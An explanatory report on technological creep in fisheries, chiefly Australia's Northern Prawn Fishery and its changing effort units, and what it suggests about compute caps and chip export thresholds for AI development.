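# Technological creep in fisheries and what it shows about caps on AI computation

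## What fishing limits and compute caps have in common

Technological creep is the gradual rise in how much a fishing boat can catch in a day as its equipment, its gear and its crew's knowledge improve. It is a problem for governments that protect fish by limiting the number of boats, their engine power or their days at sea, because the limit can stay the same for years while each permitted day removes more fish. Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) that limit computation have a similar problem, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable systems with less of it. Fishery managers have dealt with creep for decades, and some have measured it and tried to correct for it. Their experience may help anyone who wants a limit on computation to remain effective as AI development becomes more efficient.

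### Why fishery managers limit boats and days

Without limits, a profitable fishery attracts more fishing until the average fisher earns little or nothing, and by then the stock may be too depleted to replace itself. *Input and Output Controls*, Pope's chapter in a managers' guidebook from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), describes two ways to limit fishing. An output control limits the catch, usually through a yearly quota in tonnes. An input control, or effort control, limits what people use to fish: the number and size of vessels, the time they spend at sea, or the product of the two.

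Quotas look like the more direct tool, but a regulator can set a safe one only by estimating the size of the stock, which "cannot be directly seen or counted". In a bad case that Pope works through, a regulator means to let the fleet take half the stock but overestimates its size by 100%, and so issues a quota equal to the entire stock.

Overestimating the stock does less harm under an effort limit than under a catch limit. A hundred days of fishing take a certain share of the stock, so if there are fewer fish than anyone thought, the catch is smaller too. Managers can also judge the effect over several years, which averages out some of the extreme estimates. Boats and days are also easier to count than fish.

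All of this holds only if a given amount of the regulated input represents "a constant ability to exploit fish", which Pope calls a major requirement of any input control. That ability has grown over the last century. A vessel of a given size can now kill a larger proportion of the fish available to it than its predecessors could, and nobody has yet found the upper limit.

### The catch equation

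A short formula shows where the condition enters. Hoyle (2024), in *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE*, a working paper for the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission, gives it as

C = qED

where C is the catch, E is fishing effort (days fished, say) and D is the average density of fish on the fishing grounds. The remaining term, q, is catchability, the share of the stock that one unit of effort removes.

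Suppose a stock holds 10,000 tonnes of fish and one boat removes a thousandth of it in a day. A limit of 100 boat-days then lets the fleet take about a tenth of the stock, or 1,000 tonnes, if we ignore depletion during the season. If better sonar and nets raise q, the fraction removed per boat-day, by a third, the fleet takes about 1,330 tonnes from the same stock, even though E is still 100 boat-days and every skipper obeys the law.

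The fishing pressure on a stock is qE, the product of catchability (q) and effort (E), and biologists track it as fishing mortality. According to FAO's *Fishing effort*, a handbook page for fishery statisticians, a good measure of effort should be proportional to that mortality. A legal limit on fishing days fixes E, but it fixes qE only if q stays constant.

Statisticians therefore distinguish nominal effort from effective effort. Nominal effort is the regulated input as counted, such as 100 days. Effective effort adjusts that count for how much fishing a vessel does per day, which depends on things like engine size, vessel length, electronics and the crew's skill. One measure used for this adjustment is fishing power, which is a vessel's catch relative to that of a standard vessel fishing the same stock at the same time.

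Effort creep is any rise in effective effort per unit of nominal effort. Technological creep is the part that comes from better equipment, gear and knowledge; the rest comes from changes in how people fish. For example, a crew that sets its nets four times a day instead of three raises its catch per day with no new equipment. *Management challenges from technological development in commercial fisheries* (Eigaard, 2010) gives the twin trawl as an example of technological creep. A boat tows two nets side by side and sweeps a path about a third wider with the same engine. A limit on vessels, horsepower and days does not account for this gain. Eigaard argues that such rules control only the physical inputs that officials can measure, and that gains in technical efficiency can cancel out a cut in the number of boats.

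### How small gains add up

If each unit of effort gains a fraction g in effectiveness every year, then after t years it does (1 + g)^t times the work it did at the start. With g at 3%, a limit of 100 days permits, ten years on, the equivalent of

100 × 1.03^10 ≈ 134

of the original days. The rate is easy to overlook in any single year. Researchers at the University of British Columbia, who went through more than 50 studies, put the average gain at about 2% a year, and even that is enough to give ten boats the fishing power of twenty in 35 years.

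Hoyle gives several reasons why progress follows a smooth curve even though a boat either has satellite navigation or does not. The effects of separate improvements tend to multiply. New equipment usually reaches a few boats first and the rest of the fleet later, and crews need seasons of practice to get the full benefit, which spreads each jump over years. Outside fishing, a study of 53 technologies found that long-run progress wanders around an exponential path. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every one to two years. Hoyle concludes that a constant rate is a reasonable model when better information is missing, but a poor guide to what any particular fleet gained last year.

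The formula can also mislead anyone who forgets that g is an input. Eigaard reproduces a European Commission chart in which the European fleet's effective capacity keeps growing after 1992, despite schemes to shrink it. That growth comes from an assumed gain of 3% a year. If the true gain was 1%, the actual trend was quite different.

Creep can also hide a decline in the stock, which is in some ways worse than its first effect. Dividing both sides of the catch equation by E gives C/E = qD. C/E is the catch per unit of effort, which many managers watch as a sign of how many fish are left. After ten years of creep at 3%, q is up by 34%, so the density of fish could have fallen by about 26% while the catch per day stayed the same and the fishery looked stable. Pope therefore recommends scientific surveys, which do not depend on commercial catch rates. Hoyle finds that assessments that ignore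 creep will usually overestimate the stock.

### Compute, and why regulators would count it

Developers build modern AI models from data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Most of the work is in training, in which a computer processes a very large body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model performs well. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference. The unit of computation for both is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The unit of speed is operations per second (FLOP/s). A cluster of chips that sustains 10^18 FLOP/s needs about 116 days to perform 10^25 FLOP.

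*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a leading AI model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but only a few to run. A popular model answers many requests, though, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that running models already used more of the world's AI compute than training them did.

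The case that Sastry and colleagues make for regulating compute will sound familiar to a fishery manager. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count. They sit in large buildings that draw a lot of power, and very few companies make the advanced ones. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hard to trace, and nobody has a good way to quantify talent. Regulators ultimately care about what a model can do, and training compute is "only a high-level proxy" for that. They measure compute because they can, and hope that its relation to capabilities stays steady.

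A compute cap is a binding upper limit. In this report, a threshold only triggers duties such as reporting or safety testing, and a developer who accepts those duties may exceed it. The literature often uses "threshold" for both. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) separates "strict" thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. The rules surveyed in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), including the EU's AI Act, all set "regulated" thresholds, and their duties all attach to training a model rather than running it. Caps appear in proposals such as the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which combines a prohibition with monitoring from a lower level.

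The same distinction applies to fishing licences. Pope notes that in many countries an owner could traditionally get a boat licence by filling in a form and paying a nominal fee. These licences produce useful statistics, but they do not limit fishing until the government also closes the list to new entrants.

### What plays the part of catchability

Compute efficiency is the AI capability that a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Better model designs, training methods and data all raise it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures it either as the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability or as the rise in capability at a fixed compute budget. The rise in capability is the more direct worry for a cap, because the law fixes the compute budget. A regulator can use the fall in required compute to work out how far the cap would have to come down to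 keep a given capability out of reach.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes price performance, measured in FLOP per dollar, from algorithmic efficiency, the performance achieved per FLOP. Only algorithmic efficiency resembles catchability. Cheaper chips are more like cheaper fuel. They make it more tempting to reach the limit, and they would undermine a limit set in dollars, but they do not change what 10^25 FLOP can achieve.

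AI's counterpart to effective effort is effective compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) defines it by how much more computation would have been needed to scale up the models of 2012 to the capabilities of 2018. By that measure, more hardware and better algorithms together increased the effective compute available to the largest experiments by a factor of about 7.5 million in six years.

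| In a fishery | In AI |
|---|---|
| Fleet capacity (boats, engine power) | Speed of the hardware (FLOP/s) |
| Nominal effort (days fished) | Compute used (FLOP) |
| Catchability, q | Compute efficiency (capability per FLOP) |
| Effective effort | Effective compute |
| Fishing pressure, qE | The capability that the cap is meant to restrain |
| Density of fish, D | No clear counterpart |

The upper rows fit well. Capacity multiplied by time gives effort, just as operations per second multiplied by seconds give FLOP. The central claim also carries over, because a law that fixes the number of FLOP does not fix capability if capability per FLOP rises. People who propose compute limits acknowledge this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that innovation will soon make any fixed threshold outdated, and Barnett argues that a prohibited level of training compute would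 have to fall as efficiency improves, with estimates of the yearly reduction in compute needed for a given capability ranging from threefold to sixtyfold.

Still, the mapping is a hypothesis and may not hold everywhere. Fishing draws down a stock, but training a model uses up nothing comparable, which is why the last row is empty. A limit on fishing days usually applies to a fleet's total, whereas the proposed compute caps mostly apply to each training run separately, so they resemble a limit on boat size at least as much as a limit on total fishing. Capability is also not proportional to compute. Performance tends to improve along a power law, with each further gain requiring a larger multiple of compute, so "capability per FLOP" is shorthand. It is safer to say that efficiency multiplies compute into effective compute, and that capability rises with effective compute.

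The most awkward problem is that compute efficiency may not be a single number. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, relies on effective compute but acknowledges the concept's limitations. An innovation might save a factor of two on a small model and a factor of ten on a very large one. Progress may also reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it produces new ones, and a single multiplier does not distinguish between the two. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the measured rate of progress depends strongly on which older algorithm is used as the baseline. A regulator who wanted a value of g for a compute cap would have to specify both the scale and the baseline.

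For fish that swim in schools, catchability (q) also changes with the size of the stock, even if nobody buys new equipment. As the stock shrinks, there are fewer schools, but each is still worth a boat's time, so a day's fishing takes a growing share of the remaining fish. Pope concludes that input controls do not suit these stocks.

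## Choosing the unit to limit

A limit on fishing effort needs a unit, such as boats, hull size, engine power, net length or days at sea. Catch depends on a combination of these, so if the law limits one, owners can spend more on the others, which economists call input substitution. Managers of Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery have changed the unit twice since 1977, both times because owners had found ways to fish harder within the old one.

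The fishery lies off Australia's tropical north coast, where trawlers tow nets along the seabed, mostly for banana and tiger prawns. The Australian Fisheries Management Authority, or AFMA, runs it today and allows 52 boats.

### Licences

Until 1977 anyone could enter the fishery. Heavy monsoon rains in 1974 had produced a catch of more than 12,500 tonnes of banana prawns, and new boats arrived quickly over the next few years. Industry members of a new advisory committee then asked for a halt, and the government declared a three-year moratorium on new vessels. The effect was disappointing, according to Jarrett's *Initial Allocation of Unitisation (Boat/Engine Units) as Harvesting Rights*. The entry criteria were so loose that the government issued 292 licences, although only 145 trawlers had fished the year before.

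Owners could also move a licence from a small boat to a large one. A government shipbuilding subsidy covered about 20% of the cost of a trawler about 23 metres long, and from 1980 the owner of a smaller boat could replace it with one of that size without penalty. Jarrett counts 117 trawlers built under the scheme between July 1977 and June 1982 in *Changes in Fleet Capacity and Ownership of Harvesting Rights*.

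The new boats froze their catch on board, whereas the old ones kept prawns on ice or in chilled brine and had to return to port once or twice a week. Before the freezer boats, vessels spent 11% of the available fishing year in the fishery, and by 1990 they spent 80%. Licences fixed the number of boats but left their size, engines, freezers and days at sea to the owners.

### Hull and engine units

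Officials first proposed in 1979 to rate each boat by the size of its hull, but dropped the idea. Industry and a new advisory committee wanted any such system to include engine power as well, and to be something that officers could enforce. After two years of negotiation the government introduced it in 1984. Each boat needed one B-class unit, which was the right to fish, and a number of A-class units that depended on its size and engine. AFMA's *Northern Prawn Fishery Management Plan 1995* (1995) gives the rating as

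A-class units = (L × B × D × 0.2120141) + P

where L, B and D are the boat's length, breadth and depth in metres, and P is the engine's maximum continuous power in kilowatts. Take a trawler 22 metres long, 6.5 metres broad and 3.5 metres deep, with a 300-kilowatt engine. It has 106 hull units and 300 engine units, so its owner needs 406. (Both of Jarrett's papers print the formula as if the two parts were multiplied. That would give this one boat about 31,800 units, more than half of the 53,844 that the 1995 plan allowed for the whole fishery.)

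An owner who wanted a bigger boat or engine had to buy units from someone else, so in principle the fleet's total capacity could not grow. But there was some slack from the start, because the government gave every boat at least 375 units, even if it rated fewer. It did this because owners of small boats had missed out on the shipbuilding subsidy. The extra units went unused until the owner fitted a stronger engine or bought a larger boat.

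The formula also counted one kilowatt as equal to 4.7 cubic metres of hull, regardless of how much each contributed to the catch. People in the fishery thought this reasonable at the time, and Jarrett judges that the system worked fairly well in its early years.

Jarrett reports that an A-class unit sold for 50 to 100 Australian dollars in 1985 and 6,500 dollars in 2000. At the later price, an owner who lowered an engine's official rating by 50 kilowatts saved 325,000 dollars without necessarily losing any power. The owner also paid less in annual fees, which the government charged per unit.

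Some of the savings came from the hull. The formula uses breadth and depth measured only at the middle of the boat, so a hull that is small there rates fewer units. Designers began to add "tonnage wells" and "stepped-down accommodation", which earlier designs did not have and which let a bigger boat rate the same number of units.

Engines left more room to get around the limit. The AFMA plan counted the power the manufacturer specified for that type of engine, which is not always the power the engine delivers at sea. As Jarrett describes it, manufacturers set the continuous rating lower than before, and skippers got the difference back by running the engine faster. Changing the injectors and fuel settings after installation also raised the power, and nobody rated the engine again.

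The plan contained defences against this. It identified each engine by model, serial number, build number and turbocharger part number. Owners had to notify AFMA before altering or replacing one, and an engine's registered rating could never go down, even if the engine moved to another boat. But an officer who boards a trawler at sea would find it much harder to measure the power at the propeller than to read a serial number. Jarrett concludes that there was no practical way to enforce the rules on boat size and engine power at a reasonable cost.

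A separate rule slowed the redesign at first. From 1987 an owner who replaced a boat had to give up an extra licence, so few owners built new boats and the fleet aged. The government lifted that rule at the end of 1992, and owners began to order new trawlers that had more fishing power than most of the older boats but counted as considerably fewer units. Owners who had not taken advantage of the way units were counted resented this, since they paid higher fees for the same amount of fishing.

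### Length of net

In 2000 the fishery switched to a unit based on the net. The headrope is the rope along the top of a trawl net's mouth, and its length limits how wide the net can open. AFMA's *Northern Prawn Fishery Amendment Management Plan 1999 (No. NPF 02)* (1999) created "gear rights", each worth 10 centimetres of headrope and 11.5 centimetres of footrope, the matching rope along the bottom. Lawyers advised that the change should not redistribute wealth among owners, so each A-class right became one gear right. The owner of the 406-unit trawler could now tow 40.6 metres of headrope behind a boat of any size.

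This was a better unit for three reasons. An inspector can measure a rope in port. The net catches the prawns, whereas the hull and engine only help to pull it. And AFMA can change the length each right allows without changing anyone's share. The first allocation was already about 15% below the amount of net the fleet had towed in 1997.

Still, the length of the headrope is only part of what determines the catch. Roughly, the area of seabed that a trawler sweeps each hour is

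H × r × v

where H is the total length of headrope, r is the spread ratio (how far the net opens compared with the length of its rope) and v is the towing speed. A gear right limits only H. A stronger engine can raise both r and v, and the 1999 plan had just abolished the engine units.

The fleet's engines duly grew, from an average rated power of 378 kilowatts in 2008 to 450 in 2022, and the largest engine went from 495 to 691 (Parker, Deng and colleagues, 2023, *Revision of the Northern Prawn Trawl Fishery fishing power data series*). Owners also bought nets made of thinner twine, which probably cause less drag. Both changes affect an index that Parker and colleagues use to track how much seabed the fleet can sweep. The number of nets each boat tows was just as important.

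### From two nets to four

Suppose a trawler replaces two nets with four that are half as wide. The total headrope length is the same. But if the nets keep their shape, each small one needs only a quarter of the netting of a large one, so the four together have about half as much as the two did. Less netting means less drag, so the boat can open its nets wider or tow them faster.

Most of the fleet towed four nets until managers banned the practice in 1987. Around 2005, the industry asked to use four nets again to cut fishing costs. AFMA was willing to allow this if it did not increase effort, so it needed to know what length of headrope on four nets was equivalent to a given length on two.

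A 2005 engineering study by Sterling and colleagues, whose summary Parker and colleagues reprint, tried to work out how much headrope a trawler's owner should give up in exchange for using four nets. Sterling's group used a computer model of every trawler in the 2004 fleet to estimate how much more each would catch with four nets. The answers depended heavily on how skippers would behave.

| What stays the same after the switch | Gain in catch | Cut needed if catch falls in step with headrope | Cut needed if boats work their smaller nets harder |
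|---|---|---|---|
| Engine power | 19–26% | 16–21% | 32–51% |
| Towing speed | 10–16% | 9–14% | 10–18% |
| Catch per metre of headrope | None | None | Does not apply |

The last column is awkward for a regulator. If AFMA shortens a boat's nets and the engine keeps running at full power, the boat tows them faster and stretches them wider, which recovers part of what the cut took away. Cancelling a gain of about a quarter then takes a cut of a third to a half. An owner can also buy more rights, and the cut needed then depends on how many, which Sterling's group could not predict. The bottom row was also a real possibility, because AFMA had just cut the fleet's gear by 25% and many in the industry believed that boats were already towing their two small nets as fast and as wide as they would go.

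AFMA settled on 10% less headrope for a boat with four nets than for a boat with two. AFMA's *Explanatory Statement, Northern Prawn Fishery Management (Fishing Capacity) Determination 2021* (2021) gives the purpose as keeping effort neutral when a boat converts. By then, a gear right had shrunk from its original 10 centimetres of headrope to 9 for a boat with two nets, so a boat with four got 8.1. The owner of 406 rights could tow 36.5 metres on two nets or 32.9 on four. For the whole fishery, AFMA's *Northern Prawn Fishery Management (Fishing Capacity) Determination 2021* (2021) allowed about 3,193 metres on two nets or 2,873 on four. AFMA still gave the same values per right in September 2025. The Federal Register of Legislation lists the 2021 determination as in force until 15 June 2026, and its *Northern Prawn Fishery (Fishing Capacity) Determination 2025* (2025) has since replaced it.

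A cut of 10% was probably too small. It was close to the smallest cut that the 2005 study supported if four nets gave any advantage at all. That study assumed that engine power and towing speed would stay constant. Parker and colleagues found that neither had, and they think the gain in catch was in all likelihood larger than the study had predicted. The share of the fleet towing four nets also rose from 28% in 2008 to 96% in 2021, when only two boats still towed two. This is weaker evidence that the cut was too small, because four nets were expected to save money even if they caught no more.

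They also report that boats with four nets score 1.56 times as high on the swept-area index as boats with two. It would be a mistake to read this as 56% more prawns, or even as the effect of the nets alone. If every boat that switched had gained a factor of 1.56, the fleet's average would have risen between 2008 and 2021 by

(0.04 + 0.96 × 1.56) / (0.72 + 0.28 × 1.56) ≈ 1.33

The index in fact rose by a factor of 1.32, which leaves none of the increase to be explained by the stronger engines and thinner twine that Parker and colleagues say also contributed. The 1.56 most likely already includes some of the effect of the engines and twine, because the boats with four nets tended to have them.

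The exchange rate also needs a new entry whenever someone devises another net arrangement. AFMA had to add one for three nets in 2011, and it has another for "tongue" nets, which have an extra towing line to the middle of the headrope. Both use the same 10%, though the arrangements are unlikely to all have exactly the same advantage over two ordinary nets.

### Engine power in Europe

The European Union relies mainly on catch quotas, but it still limits the total tonnage of each member country's fleet and its total engine power in kilowatts, the unit that Australia gave up. An owner who wants to bring in a new vessel must remove at least as much capacity from the fleet.

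The vessels that owners withdraw under such schemes often catch less per kilowatt than those that stay. Eigaard notes that they tend to be the oldest and least efficient, or were about to stop fishing anyway. Replacing an old boat with a new one of the same rating can also raise the catch substantially. When the Faroe Islands, which are outside the EU, moved from catch quotas to effort limits, owners of pair trawlers (two boats that tow one net between them) bought modern vessels with the same nominal capacity as their old ones. The new vessels towed faster and for longer, and the catch of saithe per day rose by 50%.

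Some European rules also use engine power as a threshold. Beam trawlers with engines of more than 221 kilowatts (300 horsepower) may not fish in certain coastal waters of the North Sea, including an area that protects young plaice. Shipyards responded by building Eurocutters, a class of vessel with engines officially rated at or just below 221 kilowatts.

An official rating can also understate an engine's true power, much as in Australia, because a manufacturer can sell one engine at several ratings by adjusting its fuel supply, and a mechanic can later undo the adjustment. In 2023 the EU amended its control rules to require some of the more powerful trawlers to carry devices that continuously record engine power.

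### Chips that fit under the line

This has already happened several times with export controls on AI chips. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence to sell the most powerful ones to China. The rule applied to chips that reached two thresholds. The first was a processing-speed score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters when thousands of them train a model together.

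The A100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, scored 4,992 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later did the same with its next generation of chips, offering the H800 in China. Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, a designer could avoid it by giving up whichever feature buyers would miss least. Australia's formula was harder to avoid this way because it added hull size to engine power, so a smaller hull reduced a boat's total but never brought it to zero.

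In October 2023 the department dropped the limit on data exchange and applied the 4,800 limit to processing speed alone. It also added a measure of speed per square millimetre of chip, because a buyer could otherwise have assembled a powerful system from many small chips that each fell below the limit. Sellers had to notify the government before selling chips in a lower tier, which began at a score of 2,400.

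Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. It was much slower at arithmetic than the H100, the company's leading chip at the time, but it read its memory faster. Running a trained model, called inference, often involves more time reading memory than calculating, so the H20 was very useful for it. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, and this time the criteria included memory speed. A few months later the government agreed to license sales again.

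The engines were misdeclared, but nobody had to misdeclare anything to sell an A800 or an H20, and anyone with the chip can test its speed. The regulator knew what it was counting, but features it did not count also mattered. Both kinds of failure occurred in the Northern Prawn Fishery, and they call for different remedies. More inspections would have caught some of the altered engines but done nothing about a tonnage well.

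### Tests for a good unit

A good unit should be hard to redesign around. One way to check is to find the easiest change that lowers the count and ask how much fishing or computing the owner gives up by making it. For an engine, the change was a lower number on the specification sheet, and the owner gave up nothing. For the A800, it was slower data exchange, so buyers lost some performance, though evidently not enough to put them off. The check is worth repeating as units become more valuable, because a redesign that doesn't justify a naval architect's fee when a unit is worth 100 dollars easily justifies it at 6,500.

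The unit should also be easy to verify, preferably by measuring the thing itself in the state in which people use it. Headrope length is easy to check this way. Engine power is hard to verify because the official figure describes a setting that the owner can change after the inspector leaves.

The unit to limit should also be close to the result that matters. In a trawl fishery, the hull carries an engine, which pulls a net across the seabed to catch prawns. The further back in this chain a regulator sets the limit, the more steps fishers can improve to catch more prawns without exceeding it.

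| Unit | Cheapest way around it | Ease of checking | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat licence | Buy a bigger boat | Very easy | Size, engine, gear, time at sea |
| Hull and engine units | Lower the engine's official rating | Hard at sea | Nets, electronics, skill |
| Headrope length | Tow more and smaller nets | Easy in port | Engine power, towing speed, spread |
| Chip speed and data exchange (2022) | Slow down the data exchange | Easy with the chip in hand | Memory, number of chips |
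| Chip speed and density (2023) | Improve the memory | Easy with the chip in hand | Memory, number of chips |

A unit that does well on one of the last two tests often does badly on the other. Swept area would be a better unit than headrope, but it is harder to check. AFMA already has some of the data it would need, because every boat carries a satellite tracker that records its speed. Sterling's group considered such records more accurate than their own model. Measuring the spread of the nets would require sensors on the gear. A regulator that keeps choosing units closer to the catch ends up limiting the catch itself, which is an output control and has its own problems.

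Jarrett adds that the unit should be easy to adjust. This seems right to me only in combination with the others, but it matters a lot because every unit so far has left something out. Under the old system, managers could shrink the fleet's capacity only by taking units away, and a compulsory cut in 1993 left some owners with too few to fish at all. With gear rights, AFMA can shorten the rope each right allows without changing anyone's share.

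For AI, a regulator could count chips, their rated speed, or the operations (FLOP) that a developer performs in training a model. Chips are the easiest to count but the furthest from the result. Training FLOP is closer but harder to verify, because counting the chips in a building gives an inspector only the maximum they could have performed, and finding out what they did takes records or monitoring. An obvious way around a cap on training FLOP is to train within it and use more computation to run the model afterwards. A regulator could count both, but would then need an exchange rate between them, and would face the same difficulty AFMA had in comparing two nets with four.

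## Measuring how fast a unit of fishing effort gains power

Whatever unit of fishing effort a regulator chooses, boats will probably catch more with it over time, and the regulator needs to know how much more. The most obvious measure is catch per day (C/E), which equals the boats' fishing power (q) times the density of fish (D). It rises when either one does, and the regulator cannot separate the two causes using only the fleet's own records. If catch per day rises by 10%, the boats may have become 10% better at fishing, or there may be 10% more prawns.

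To tell which it is, researchers need a second comparison. They can compare boats that fish the same stock at the same time, so that fish density is the same for all of them, or use a measure of density that does not come from the fleet. Where neither is possible, they ask people who know the fishery.

### Boats with and without new equipment

Suppose two trawlers fish the same ground in the same week, and only one has satellite positioning (GPS). Both are fishing the same prawns, so if one consistently catches more week after week, the difference must come from the boats or their crews. Researchers can make this comparison across thousands of boat-days with a statistical model called a regression. It estimates how the logarithm of each day's catch depends on the equipment on board and on the year, season and place, which stand in for abundance. The model uses logarithms because improvements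 raise the catch by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. A coefficient of 0.04 for a device means that it adds about 4% to the catch, whether the catch is large or small.

In *The impact of global positioning systems and plotters on fishing power*, Robins, Wang and Die applied the method to commercial catches of tiger prawns in the Northern Prawn Fishery. A GPS receiver gives a boat's position, and a plotter draws its track on a screen, so a skipper can return to a productive strip of seabed. Boats with GPS alone had 4% more fishing power than boats with neither device. Boats with both had 7% more in the first year, 9% in the second and 12% in the third. These figures should not be added together, because all four are measured against boats with neither device. The total gain after three years was 12%.

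Five of those twelve percentage points came after the first year, as skippers learned to use a machine they already had. A study that stopped after one season would have missed them, and so would a correction that adjusted for each device only when it was installed.

The method can only measure recorded improvements. Hoyle notes that data usually cover major items of equipment but leave out smaller improvements. Marchal, Andersen and colleagues (2007), in *Impact of technological creep on fishing effort and fishing mortality*, interviewed skippers in French, Danish and Basque fleets. Their results suggest that crew size, the type of groundrope, the length of net used each day and the number of net drums may all substantially affect catches, although fishing statistics do not traditionally include them. Other improvements, such as better satellite maps of sea temperature, happen off the boat.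 The method therefore usually underestimates the total gain in fishing power.

The estimate for a single device can also be too high, because the boats that buy it first often differ from the rest to begin with. Eigaard found that GPS spread fastest among the largest vessels in the Danish trawler fleet, so a simple comparison would attribute some of the effect of a bigger boat to GPS. Robins and colleagues' model allowed for differences between boats, which should remove much of this problem.

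Rapid adoption is harder to deal with because it soon leaves no boats without the new technology for comparison. In the Northern Prawn Fishery, Parker and colleagues found that boats generally installed a new technology within three years of its first appearance. The model can overestimate the technology's effect on catches if prawns are abundant during those years, or underestimate it if they are scarce.

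The measured gain also depends on the unit of effort. French tuna boats in the Indian Ocean fish around floating objects, many of which now carry echosounders that report by satellite how much fish is underneath. One study that Hoyle cites found that the echosounders raised the catch per set of the net by about 10%. They also save searching time, so a boat can set its net more often in a day. A regulator who limits days at sea would need to count both gains.

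### New boats and old boats

Many fisheries' logbooks identify each vessel but record little about its equipment. Researchers can then give each boat its own constant in the regression, known as a vessel effect, which reflects how much that boat catches compared with others in the same conditions. If boats with high constants replace boats with low ones, the fleet has gained fishing power. Researchers estimate this gain by running the model with and without the constants and comparing the two trends.

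Hoyle applied this to Japanese longliners, which set lines carrying 3,000 to 4,000 baited hooks. In the western Pacific between 1980 and 1998, replacing vessels added a median of 0.72% a year to fishing power for bigeye tuna and 0.76% for yellowfin.

A vessel effect stays the same for as long as the boat fishes, so the method misses every improvement to an existing boat. If a whole fleet installed sonar one winter and no boat left, the estimated gain would be zero. Hoyle thinks that replacing boats probably accounts for less than half of the total improvement, particularly in recent years. The method therefore tends to underestimate the improvement, though it can err in either direction when boats switch between species. For example, a crew that starts to pursue bigeye will appear to have become worse at catching yellowfin.

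Gaps in the records can lower the figure further. A later analysis of the Japanese fleet covered 1952 to 2010, but vessel effects were available only from 1976, so the model could not register any gain from new vessels in the first 24 years. For yellowfin in the core of the fishery, the average over the whole period came to 1.3% a year. Hoyle attributes the entire gain to the last 34 of the 58 years:

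(1.013^58)^(1/34) ≈ 1.022

That is 2.2% a year, from the same data.

### The fleet and an independent survey

A research vessel that tows the same net in the same way every year measures fish density independently of the fleet. Researchers can divide the fleet's catch per day by the survey's catch and follow the ratio over time. If the fleet's catch per day holds steady for ten years while the survey's catch falls by 25%, the fleet's catchability has risen by a third.

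This method counts everything that affects catchability, including skill, information and changes that nobody recorded. It also counts changes in the fish, which regressions on equipment cannot detect. A tuna that escapes a hook may learn to avoid the next one, and boats tend to remove the boldest fish first, so the remaining fish may be harder to catch even as the equipment improves.

Hoyle considers comparison with a baseline the best available approach, but both series vary a lot from year to year. If random variation shifts the ratio by about 20% in a typical year, ten years of data would give the annual rate of creep with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, which is as large as the creep in many fleets. Twenty years of data would reduce the error to about 0.8 points, but the fleet would have been gaining power all that time.

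Few fisheries have a suitable survey, although Western Australia's rock lobster fishery does. The comparison may also overstate creep where fish gather in schools, because catches there can stay high while the stock declines.

Tuna scientists often have no survey, so they compare one kind of fishing with another. Kolody (2018), as reported by Hoyle, compared purse seiners, which draw a net around a whole school, with longliners. Relative to the longliners, the purse seiners' fishing power grew by 1.25% a year for yellowfin and 4.1% for bigeye. Both figures use the same estimate of how much the purse seiners fished, so the wide gap between them suggests that neither is very precise. If the longliners were also improving, these figures understate the purse seiners' improvement, so Hoyle provisionally adds 0.25 to 0.75 percentage points a year.

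### Expert judgement

Where the records are too poor for any of these methods, researchers can ask skippers, gear makers and scientists to estimate how much each change increased fishing power. This is sometimes the only way to measure the effect of changes that logbooks don't record. But a trawler's catch varies so much from day to day that even an experienced skipper would struggle to notice a 5% improvement. Skippers may also understate the gains because they know a high estimate could lead to fewer fishing days. People may overstate the typical gain if they remember a device that transformed their fishing and forget those that made no difference. There is no general reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and no general way to know in advance which will be larger.

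### A sixfold rise in the Northern Prawn Fishery

Scientists working on the Northern Prawn Fishery combine regression, engineering and expert judgement in one fishing-power index. Parker and colleagues describe a model that first relates each boat's daily catch of tiger prawns, plus half its catch of endeavour prawns, to the abundance of prawns, the hours trawled and the boat's characteristics. The model then predicts what the boats that fished in each of the other years would have caught with the stock at its 1984 level. Any change in the predicted catch must then come from the boats and how, when and where they fish.

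The index rose about sixfold between 1970 and 2021. Over 51 years this is

6^(1/51) ≈ 1.036

or 3.6% a year. The parts of the index multiply together, and Parker and colleagues give enough detail to separate them roughly.

| Part of the index | Growth, 1970–2021 | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Seabed swept per hour (engines, nets, towing gear) | × 2.86 | 2.1% |
| Trawling hours, autopilot, radar, early echosounders | × 1.70 | 1.0% |
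| Navigation, hull type, fishing grounds and other factors | about × 1.2 | 0.4% |
| Whole index | about × 6 | 3.6% |

The first row comes from an engineering model of each trawler and its nets. Longer working days account for most of the increase in the second row. The recorded average rose from roughly 9 hours of trawling a day in 1970 to 14 in 2021, which by itself multiplies the catch by about 1.45 and leaves only about 17% for the autopilots, radar and echosounders. Longer hours are effort creep but not technological creep. The figures for hours in the early years are also uncertain, since scientists had to fill gaps in the logbooks.

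Navigation is the most influential item in the third row, especially after 2000. The fleet's shift of effort towards the area with the highest catch rates also contributed. Trawlers now carry devices that let turtles and other unwanted animals out of the net. These devices slightly reduce fishing power because some prawns also escape, which lowers the catch by about 1%.

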